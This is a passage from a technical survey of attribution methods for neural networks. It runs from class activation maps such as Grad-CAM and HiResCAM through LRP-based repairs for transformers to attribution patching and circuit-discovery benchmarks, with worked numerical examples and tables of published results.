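Most of the methods so far score individual pixels. Class activation maps stop at a late convolutional layer and show which region of the image supports a class. A convolutional layer outputs one grid, called a feature map, for each channel. Each channel applies the same filter at every position, so its map records where the filter's pattern occurs. The patterns are edges and colours in early layers and often parts of objects in late layers. The fully connected layers that follow in some networks discard position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail.

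### CAM

The original method, class activation mapping (CAM), comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It requires a network that ends in a particular way. Global average pooling replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with its average, and one linear layer turns the averages into class scores. Let Ak(i, j) be the activation of map k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions, and wk the weight from map k to the class. The target score is then

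f(x) = Σk wk · (1/Z) Σij Ak(i, j) = (1/Z) Σij [ Σk wk·Ak(i, j) ].

The bracketed term is the class activation map, derived simply by swapping the two sums. The map's average over all positions equals the target score if the linear layer has no bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. CAM therefore decomposes the target score over positions in the last layer, relative to a baseline where every activation is zero.

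For example, take two feature maps, written row by row:

A1 = [[3, 0], [0, 1]] and A2 = [[0, 2], [2, 0]].

Both feature maps average 1. With weights of 2 and −1, the target score is 2 − 1 = 1, and CAM gives [[6, −2], [−2, 2]], which also averages 1. The strongest support for the class is at the top left.

ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets already end this way. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace them and retrain the network. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, the change raised VGG-16's top-1 classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%.

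### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by taking the weights from the gradient. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the feature maps of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Backpropagate the target score to that layer, which gives a gradient at every position of every map.
3. Average the gradient over each map to get one weight per map.
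4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Set negative values to zero.
6. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation.

As a formula, steps 3 to 5 are

αk = (1/Z) Σij ∂f/∂Ak(i, j), map(i, j) = max(0, Σk αk·Ak(i, j)).

The target can be any differentiable output. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the method to image captions and answers to questions about pictures.

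In a network that ends in pooling, the gradient is wk/Z at every position, so its average is also wk/Z. Grad-CAM then gives the CAM map divided by Z, with negative values set to zero. In the example, the weights are 0.5 and −0.25, and the sum in step 4 is [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]. Its four values add up to the target score of 1.

When Selvaraju and colleagues left out step 5, the method failed to locate the object in 74.98% of images, up from 59.65%. They attribute the increase to negative values that mark other classes. To show evidence against a class, they reverse the sign of the gradient before step 3, which in the example gives [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]].

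### When averaging misplaces the evidence

Now suppose that the same two feature maps feed into a linear layer that has a separate weight for each position, with no pooling and no bias. The gradients are the layer's weights, and they happen to be

[[2, 0], [0, 0]] for A1 and [[0, −1], [0, 0]] for A2.

The target score is 2·3 − 1·2 = 4, and the bottom row has no influence on it. The average gradients are still 0.5 and −0.25, as in the pooled network, so Grad-CAM gives the same map for both networks, [[1.5, 0], [0, 0.5]] after negative values are set to zero. A quarter of the map's total lies at the bottom right, where both gradients are zero. That 0.5 was correct in the pooled network, because the bottom right contributed to the score there.

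Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each activation by the gradient at its own position and then add up the maps:

map(i, j) = Σk Ak(i, j) · ∂f/∂Ak(i, j).

In the example, this gives [[6, −2], [0, 0]], whose entries sum to the target score of 4, or [[6, 0], [0, 0]] if the negative value is set to zero. HiResCAM is gradient × input applied to feature maps instead of pixels.

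Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights only positions that raise the class score when the map comes from the last convolutional layer and only a single linear layer follows. In that case, the gradients are the linear layer's weights, and their products with the activations are the terms that the network adds up to compute the score. The proof doesn't cover maps from earlier layers or networks with several fully connected layers. There, HiResCAM can fail as gradient × input does, for example by assigning zero to evidence that has saturated a later unit.

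Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps on the standard ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, so Draelos and Carin compared them on versions built without the final pooling. They measured the distance between each map and the positions the network used, which was zero for HiResCAM on all twenty object classes and ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 for Grad-CAM. HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition, because its own formula supplies the reference, but the Grad-CAM figures show that averaging changes maps in practice. Crowd workers judged the Grad-CAM regions larger for most classes. On chest scans, some Grad-CAM maps made a network appear to detect lung abnormalities from the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM placed the evidence in the lungs.

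The choice between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM matters only for some networks, depending on their final layers. At the last layer of a standard ResNet, it makes no difference. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) compared attribution methods on ImageNet photographs using five networks, three of them ResNets. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM had the same overlap with the objects to two decimal places and almost identical scores on a removal test.

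### What a class activation map adds and what it loses

These maps are more compact than pixel gradients and depend more clearly on the class. When Selvaraju and colleagues tested a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM, unlike Guided Backpropagation, highlighted only the animal whose class they had selected.

They also used the maps to find a fault in a classifier. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on 250 pictures of each from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90%. A coarse map was enough here because they needed only to distinguish evidence on the face from evidence on the clothes and equipment.

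Coarse maps are a bigger problem when the evidence is small or thin. On VGG-16 the grid is 14 × 14, and Selvaraju and colleagues suggest this is why a segmentation system trained from Grad-CAM maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. The medical review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) also warns that CAM may overlook small or subtle structures in tissue.

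The finished map also no longer adds up to the target score. Dropping the negative values removes the evidence against the class, and rescaling removes the size of the score. Every map that is not blank peaks at 1, even if the network gives the class almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999, and found that the cat and dog maps still located both animals. They describe this as robustness to adversarial noise. It also means that a user who saw only those two maps could not tell that the network had given both classes almost no probability.

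### The original results

The first evaluation of Grad-CAM, on VGG-16, used the ImageNet localisation task. An image counts as correct only if the network predicts the right class and a box drawn around the highlighted region matches the object. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum and drew the box around the largest connected piece.

| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
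|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| CAM (retrained network) | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM on the top-1 measure comes from the classifier. Dividing each method's success rate by the share of images classified correctly shows that, among those images, the box was right for about 62% with Grad-CAM, 64% with CAM and 56% with gradients. Grad-CAM's lead over gradients is larger and does not come from the classifier, since both methods explained the same network.

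The second test compared the maps with the results of occluding image patches. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the network than all existing methods. The figures support a more modest claim, because a correlation of 0.254 is weak and occlusion itself misses evidence that appears in two places.

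Neither test measures every property a user might want. In a separate comparison of design choices, replacing each gradient with its absolute value lowered the top-1 localisation error from 59.65% to 58.19% but made the maps look slightly worse. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the task barely tests whether a method can tell two classes apart.

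### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on these methods and find that most differ in how they weight the maps, which layer they use and how they test the result. The best-known variants change the weights.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted to stop small objects from fading when a larger one of the same class is present. They imagine three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which a pattern occupies 15, 4 and 2 cells. If activations and gradients are 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest pattern almost disappears. Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive gradients and multiplies each by a coefficient before adding them up. In the form usually programmed, the coefficient for a gradient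 g is

1 / (2 + g·S),

where S is the sum of the activations in that map. The three weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, which are much closer together.

In a real network, the coefficient has little effect. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed it for 10,000 photographs on VGG-16. The product g·S was usually small compared with 2, so most coefficients were close to one half. With a constant coefficient, the weights in the example return to the proportions 15 : 4 : 2, and the small pattern fades as it does in Grad-CAM. The formula is also unstable, because the denominator approaches zero when g·S comes close to −2. The most extreme coefficients were about −1.4 million and 560,000.

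Lerma and Lucas also object that the derivation uses a single equation to determine many coefficients and treats them as constants, although they depend on the activations. They compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x.

Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM in its original tests. When VGG-16 received only the parts of ImageNet photographs that the map highlighted, its confidence fell by an average of 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. Lerma and Lucas attribute the improvement to excluding negative gradients, and note that Chattopadhyay and colleagues themselves found that performance dropped significantly when they included those gradients. Grad-CAM restricted to positive gradients is simpler than Grad-CAM++ and avoids its unstable coefficients. Some software computes this version under the name Grad-CAM, so comparing published maps requires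 checking the code.

LayerCAM, like HiResCAM, weights each position separately, but it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying them by the activations. The two methods give the same result on the two-map example but differ where evidence for and against a class occurs at the same position. If A2 also had an activation of 2 and a gradient of −1 at the top left, HiResCAM would give that cell 6 − 2 = 4, while LayerCAM would still give it 6.

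| Method | Weight of one activation | Two-map example |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient over the map | [[1.5, 0], [0, 0.5]] |
| Grad-CAM++ | Sum of the map's positive gradients, each times its coefficient | [[0.6, 0], [0, 0.2]] |
| HiResCAM | Gradient at that position | [[6, 0], [0, 0]] |
| LayerCAM | Gradient at that position, or zero if negative | [[6, 0], [0, 0]] |

Grad-CAM++ still places a quarter of its map where neither gradient has any effect, because it also uses one weight for a whole feature map.

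Guided Grad-CAM keeps Grad-CAM's weights and adds detail afterwards by enlarging the Grad-CAM map and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears without the dog. But Guided Backpropagation tends to reproduce outlines whatever the class, so the stripes may be visible only because they are strong edges inside the highlighted region. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, note that the product also inherits the loss of negative gradients. The added detail raised the correlation with occlusion only slightly, from 0.254 for Grad-CAM alone to 0.261.

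Other variants compute the weights differently. *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (2019) combines SmoothGrad's averaging with the Grad-CAM++ formula. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the image with each enlarged feature map and uses the resulting class score as that map's weight. A layer with 512 maps needs 512 extra runs of the network, whereas Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass.

### Choosing the layer

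Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located objects progressively less well at earlier layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. One reason is that Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. An early filter that detects vertical edges responds to a cat, a sofa and a window frame alike, so the map's weight raises or lowers all of them together. At the input, the feature maps would be the red, green and blue channels, and Grad-CAM would produce a weighted mixture of them, which is a recoloured copy of the photograph.

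*LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) removes this difficulty by weighting each position separately. This gives usable maps from several layers, which it combines, taking rough location from the late layers and fine detail from the early ones. Gradients also become noisier further from the output. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with weights from LRP, which makes intermediate layers more usable but again requires choosing a propagation rule.

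Changing the network can also give a finer grid. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet and retrained it, which enlarged the grid from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. The top-5 localisation error fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, while the top-5 classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. This trade-off is reasonable for finding objects, but the map then explains a different, less accurate classifier.

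Even at the right layer, the last step of the procedure, enlarging the grid, relies on the doubtful assumption that each cell summarizes the pixels directly beneath it. In VGG-16, a cell of the last convolutional layer sits above a block 16 pixels wide, but the filters and pooling steps below it let it respond to a region up to 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image.

Zhang and Günther examined how much of that region the cells use. They chose one cell, changed the image step by step to push the cell's activations towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. In a ResNet-101 given an image of a bear, some cells depended on a local part such as the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells in the top row of the grid depended on the centre of the face. In a shallower network, cells depended on pixels closer to their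 own positions.

They conclude that CAM-based methods are unreliable. The published evidence is a few example pictures, so it does not establish how often an enlarged map misleads. The examples do limit what HiResCAM's proof can guarantee, because the proof concerns cells of the feature map, not pixels. A bright area at the edge of a map is worth checking directly, for example by covering the pixels there and running the network again.

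### Recent methods

Some newer methods explain a different quantity instead of changing the weights. Finer-CAM, one of the methods in the review by Eshghi and colleagues, explains the difference between the logits of two similar classes, such as two species of bird. Features that support both classes equally then cancel, as does any function common to all the logits. With Grad-CAM's weights, the result before negative values are dropped is one class's map minus the other's. Eshghi and colleagues report that this improved localisation on datasets of birds and cars, and that it works best when the two classes look similar.

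ADAPT-CAM, from Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, sets its parameters separately for each image. Part of its weight for a feature map is

(1 + λ·Q/E)^(−p),

where E is the sum of the squared gradients in the map and Q measures how quickly the gradient changes around the present activations. The method chooses λ so that λ·Q/E is 1 for a typical map in the image. If p is 0.5, a typical map gets a factor of 0.71, and one with four times the typical ratio gets 0.45. The reasoning is that a gradient is a poorer guide where it changes quickly. Further steps increase local contrast, weaken the lower-ranked maps and blur the result.

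Sahar and colleagues report results that match or exceed those of established methods on ImageNet and a flower dataset. However, they compute the gradients from the softmax probability. In a ResNet, only pooling and a linear layer lie between the final feature maps and the logits, so the curvature that Q measures comes entirely from the softmax rather than from the way the network combines features. The adjustments also mean that the scores are no longer shares of any output.

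Researchers now also use class activation maps in training. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) addresses classifiers trained on very few examples of some classes, which may learn to rely on irrelevant cues. It rescales each map to sum to 1 and treats each value as the fraction of the evidence at that position. For a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, those values are fractions of the positive evidence in the last layer. For the unpooled network in the two-map example, Grad-CAM would assign a quarter of the evidence to a position that the network does not use, and a training method that relied on the map would reproduce that error in its training signal.

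## Attribution inside transformers and language models

Class activation maps rely on the grid of positions that a convolutional network keeps until its last layers. A transformer instead processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words in a language model and small image patches in a vision transformer. Each token starts as an embedding, and every layer adds its output to the token's running total, the residual stream. In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives an attention score, a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. A small fully connected network, the MLP, then processes each token separately. In many recent models the MLP contains gates, which multiply one activation by another. Normalisation layers, usually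 LayerNorm, keep activations in a stable range. LayerNorm subtracts the activations' mean and divides by their standard deviation.

Attention, gates and normalisation all multiply or divide one input-dependent quantity by another. Gradient × input handles these products and ratios badly, and most of the networks in the earlier examples do not contain them.

### Why gradient × input breaks

A gate that multiplies 2 by 3 outputs 6. The derivative with respect to each number is the other number, so gradient × input assigns each a score of 2 × 3 = 6. The scores sum to 12, twice the output.

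Normalisation can make gradient-times-input scores sum to zero. A simplified version divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, so the first output is 0.6. The derivatives of this output are 0.128 with respect to the 3 and −0.096 with respect to the 4, and multiplying each by its input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384. They sum to zero because the sum measures how the output responds when both inputs are scaled by the same factor, and this scaling leaves the output unchanged. Holding the length constant at 5 gives scores of 0.6 and 0.

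In attention, attribution can count a token twice, once for its content and once for its effect on the attention weights. Suppose a query of 1 attends to two tokens with embeddings 1 and 0, each token's value is its embedding, and each attention score is the query times the embedding. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73. Gradient × input gives 0.93 to the first token and 0.20 to the query.

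*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) proved general versions of the last two results. LayerNorm passes back only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the relevance, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, that is about 0.001%. For an attention head, the error depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the embeddings. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum of the gradient × input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output it should have explained.

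### Holding part of the computation constant

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants while computing the explanation. This makes attention and LayerNorm linear, so the basic LRP rule can divide relevance among their inputs. In PyTorch, this takes one "detach" call per layer, which stops the gradient from flowing through the attention weights or the divisor. Gradient × input on the altered network then gives the LRP scores in one backward pass, and the network's outputs stay the same.

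*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early versions left out the MLP's activation function. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists a fix for each nonlinear part of a transformer. GELU, in the table, is a smooth function similar to ReLU that multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

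| Part | Example | Output | Gradient × input | Held constant | Repaired scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | First output of (3, 4) divided by its length | 0.6 | 0.384, −0.384 | The length | 0.6, 0 |
| Attention | Query 1, tokens 1 and 0 | 0.73 | Tokens 0.93 and 0, query 0.20 | The attention weights | Tokens 0.73 and 0, query 0 |
| GELU | x = 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 | Φ(x) | 0.84 |
| Gate | 2 × 3 | 6 | 6, 6 | Half of the product | 3, 3 |

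Ali and colleagues tested the first two repairs by starting from a sentence of placeholder tokens and restoring the real words in order of relevance. If the explanation is good, the probability of the correct class should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. On short movie reviews, the area was 0.664 for a random order, 0.847 for gradient × input, 0.855 with the attention repair alone, 0.907 with the LayerNorm repair alone and 0.908 with both. On a dataset of longer reviews, the attention repair alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911. Most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm repair, though the combination scored highest on all nine datasets.

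They then used the method to look for gender bias in a sentiment classifier by explaining the difference between its positive and negative outputs. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. But names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the classifier most strongly towards a positive output, while "chan" and "castro" were among those that pushed it most strongly towards a negative one.

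Treating attention weights as constants leaves out why the model attended to one token and not another. In the example, the query gets a score of zero, although changing it from 1 to 0 would lower the output from 0.73 to 0.5. In a language model, a word that influences which tokens the model attends to may therefore receive too little relevance.

### Keeping the attention weights in the explanation

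In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed a method that uses the attention weights. Nishankar and colleagues describe it as combining relevance with attention gradients. The resulting map depends on the class, unlike the map from Attention Rollout, but it no longer decomposes the output. In the test by Ali and colleagues, a related method by the same three researchers scored 0.821 on the short reviews, below gradient × input, though it did better on a dataset of molecules.

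AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, passes relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys. According to Nishankar and colleagues, it divides relevance equally between the factors of a product, leaves it unchanged at LayerNorm, and uses a Taylor expansion for the softmax. To first order, this expansion gives attention score ai the relevance

ai · (Ri − si · Σj Rj),

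where si is the attention weight that the softmax computes from ai, and Ri is that weight's relevance. With scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. About three quarters of the relevance disappears.

Nishankar and colleagues found a similarly large loss in practice. On vision transformers, the softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when they held the attention weights constant. Their paper elsewhere describes AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance, which is true of the rules for products and normalisation but not of the softmax rule. Yet the version with the softmax rule located objects better on a standard vision transformer. How well a method conserves relevance is therefore a poor guide to which tokens or patches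 it will highlight.

AttnLRP also runs as gradient × input with a modified backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* describes its version as equivalent to ε-LRP up to a rescaling at each layer.

### Extending the rules to new architectures

Many recent vision transformers merge neighbouring patches, restrict attention to local windows or replace the softmax with something cheaper. HiLRP, a September 2026 method from Nishankar and colleagues, avoids deriving rules for each design by sorting every operation into four types:

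- Linear maps, such as the projections that produce queries, keys and values, use the ε- or γ-rule.
- Bilinear mixing multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, such as attention weights and values. HiLRP holds one of them constant and sends all the relevance through the other.
- Normalisation and gating, which include the softmax and LayerNorm, hold the divisor or the gate constant.
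- Reindexing moves activations without combining them, as when a network divides an image into windows. The relevance moves with them.

Each rule conserves relevance apart from biases and stabilising terms, so any sequence of these operations does too. Merging four patches, for example, needs no new rule because it concatenates their activations and applies a linear map.

Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five of these networks without such rules, letting ordinary gradients fill the gaps. The relevance summed to 3.08 times the logit on one network. It summed to zero on the other four because an unrepaired normalisation layer cancels relevance, as in the (3, 4) example. The heatmaps still highlighted the right objects, so only the sum revealed the fault. This mistake is easy to make because a popular model library defines LayerNorm variants that can bypass the replacement rule without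 an error message. HiLRP's code stops if any normalisation layer runs without its rule, and anyone who adapts LRP to a new model should add a similar check.

HiLRP's pixel scores also sum to less than the logit, as noted in the discussion of LRP's rules. In the worst case, the map accounts for 13% of the logit, which is better than a map that sums to zero but far from a complete decomposition. Comparison with estimated Shapley values for image segments gives the maps some independent support. On 50 images, the rank correlation was 0.53 on each of two networks and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM's correlations were 0.52, 0.45 and 0.08, and only the difference on EfficientViT-B2 was larger than the sampling error.

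The four types do not cover every design. MobileViT-v2 normalises over the whole image, which makes every position depend on every other. Holding the image-wide mean constant made its maps worse without improving conservation. State-space models, which mix tokens through a recurrence instead of attention, would need a fifth rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which works on elementary operations instead of whole layers, using the graph that the software already records for backpropagation. It passes relevance on from an operation once that operation has received all the relevance due to it.

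### DAVE

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, reach similar repairs from the derivative itself. They write each layer of a vision transformer as L(X)·X plus a bias, where L(X) is a linear map that depends on the input X. By the product rule, the layer's derivative is

L(X) + (derivative of L)·X.

They discard the last term, which can turn tiny fluctuations in L into large gradients, as in the ripple function example in the SmoothGrad discussion. For attention, normalisation and GELU, discarding this term means holding the same quantities constant as in the table above.

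DAVE's new step is to average L over 50 altered copies of the image. Each copy gets a small spatial transformation, such as a rotation of up to 20 degrees, and a little noise. DAVE computes L for each copy and reverses the transformation before averaging, then multiplies the average by the original pixel values to get the map. A vision transformer cuts every image into patches along the same grid, which can leave a visible grid in its attribution maps. This grid stays in place when the image rotates, so rotating the results back and averaging them blurs it, while patterns that belong to the object line up. Wróbel and colleagues report more stable maps than AttnLRP's and better localisation on most of their tests.

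The scores don't necessarily add up to the logit, because the average includes linear maps from other versions of the image. DAVE also needs 50 forward and backward passes, and users have to choose the transformations by hand.

### Scoring internal components

In language models, researchers often want to know which attention heads, MLPs or single neurons produced an answer. The usual reference method is activation patching, which tests each component by intervening on it. For example, the prompt "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A second prompt swaps the names so that the answer is "John". The researcher runs the first prompt again, replaces one component's activation with its activation from the second prompt, and records how much the difference between the two names' logits changes. A large change means the component matters for this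 choice.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated change = (activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) · gradient.

Attribution patching is gradient × input with a baseline, applied to internal activations. The baseline is the activation on the second prompt, and the sign is reversed because the score predicts the effect of moving to the baseline. Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same formula but replaces the gradient with the factor by which LRP would multiply the activation.

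Holding the length constant works best when the patch leaves the overall size of the activations about the same. In the normalisation example, a patch that changes (3, 4) to (5, 0) raises the first output from 0.6 to 1, a change of 0.4. The gradient predicts a change of 0.64, while holding the length constant predicts exactly 0.4, because both vectors have length 5. If the patch instead changes (3, 4) to (3, 0), the output again rises by 0.4, but the gradient predicts 0.38 and holding the length constant predicts no change.

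Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs like the one above. The table gives the correlation with activation patching, rounded to two decimals, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
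| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 → 0.97 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs, though, attribution patching was already accurate on most models, and RelP usually added 0.03 or less. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62, so its accuracy on still larger models is uncertain. All the prompts also came from three templates for one simple task.

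On the GPT-2 models, RelP's improvement over attribution patching came only from treating parts of LayerNorm and GELU as constants. RelP did not use the attention repair in this experiment, and GPT-2 has no gates.

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the sparse autoencoder features that make Pythia-70M match a verb to its subject. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a larger set of more interpretable units. RelP found sets of features that preserved the behaviour about as well as those found by Integrated Gradients with 10 steps, and it used much less computation.

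### When components stand in for each other

Activation patching can miss an important component if another one compensates, just as occlusion missed both inputs of the small network at (1, 1). *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case inside the softmax. Suppose three tokens have attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 0.991. Lowering one of the high scores to 0 reduces the output by only 0.009, because the attention moves to the other token with the same value. Lowering both reduces it by 0.32. The gradient for each high score is only 0.0045, so it also misses the joint effect. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined.

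Their method, GIM, recomputes the softmax with all the scores halved during the backward pass. The third token's weight then rises from 0.009 to 0.063, and the gradient for the high scores at least triples. GIM also holds LayerNorm's divisor constant and halves the gradient at products. Halving is correct when both factors depend equally on the component. For example, if the component is X = 3, the product of 4X and 5X is 180, but gradient × input gives 360, so halving restores 180. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that a component that feeds only one of the factors would get half the credit it should.

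The softmax change, which is new in GIM, seems to matter least. On yes-or-no questions with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, GIM's input-token scores reached 0.69 on a measure of how far the prediction drops when the top tokens are removed. The result fell to 0.68 without the softmax change, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.36 without the LayerNorm constant. AttnLRP, which also uses the halving and the LayerNorm constant, reached 0.66, and Integrated Gradients reached 0.20.

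### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods by the circuits they find. A circuit is a set of components and connections meant to explain how a model performs a task. Each method ranks the connections. The benchmark keeps the top fraction, replaces the rest with their activations from a second prompt, and measures how much of the original difference between the right and wrong answers' logits remains. The main score is the area under the curve of this measurement plotted against circuit size, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them.

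Edin and colleagues report these scores on the public test set. Some methods were too slow to run on the larger models, so those methods have no average.

| Method | Average over all tasks | Names task, GPT-2 | Names task, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
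| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | – | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Activation patching | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

Averaging the gradient along a path works better than using a single gradient, and GIM's altered backward pass works better than either. GIM also beats activation patching on Qwen-2.5, probably because activation patching tests connections one at a time. Agreement with activation patching, the standard used to evaluate RelP, therefore doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

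The older learned mask in the table trains a score for each connection by gradient descent, and it did not perform particularly well. Matryoshka Attribution, from Arora and colleagues, also learns its ranking. It led the official leaderboard in September 2026 with 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, but these figures come from a secret test set and are not comparable with GIM's 2.13. On the public set, Arora and colleagues reran gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, AttnLRP, GIM and two other mask-learning methods, and Matryoshka Attribution beat each of them by a statistically significant margin.

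A score of 5.6 is less impressive than it looks, because a circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour exactly at every size would score 1. Higher scores mean the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does, which a method can achieve by leaving out components that favour the wrong one. Arora and colleagues train their ranking to maximise the same logit difference that the benchmark measures, so a high score is partly a result of the training target. They point out that the measure has no upper limit and gives most weight to large circuits, and propose an alternative based on how often small circuits still choose the right answer. On the benchmark's other measure, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, GIM did only about as well as Integrated Gradients.

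Combining methods may be more reliable than choosing one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several rankings worked particularly well in a competition on the benchmark, as did filtering out components with unstable effects.

Methods that pass these tests can still disagree about the same model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested RelP and attribution patching with Integrated Gradients on six tasks and five models. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores for attention heads and MLPs was 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, whereas the Integrated Gradients circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

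Overlap between the circuits for different tasks makes it harder to explain a single behaviour. Disabling a task's own Integrated Gradients circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, and for RelP the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made up of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

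### Explaining a language model's mistakes

Most of these experiments use short prompts with a known answer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) applied AttnLRP to mistakes that language models made on ordinary benchmarks. The study explained the logit of the first wrong token minus the logit of a correct alternative, so that evidence common to both cancels.

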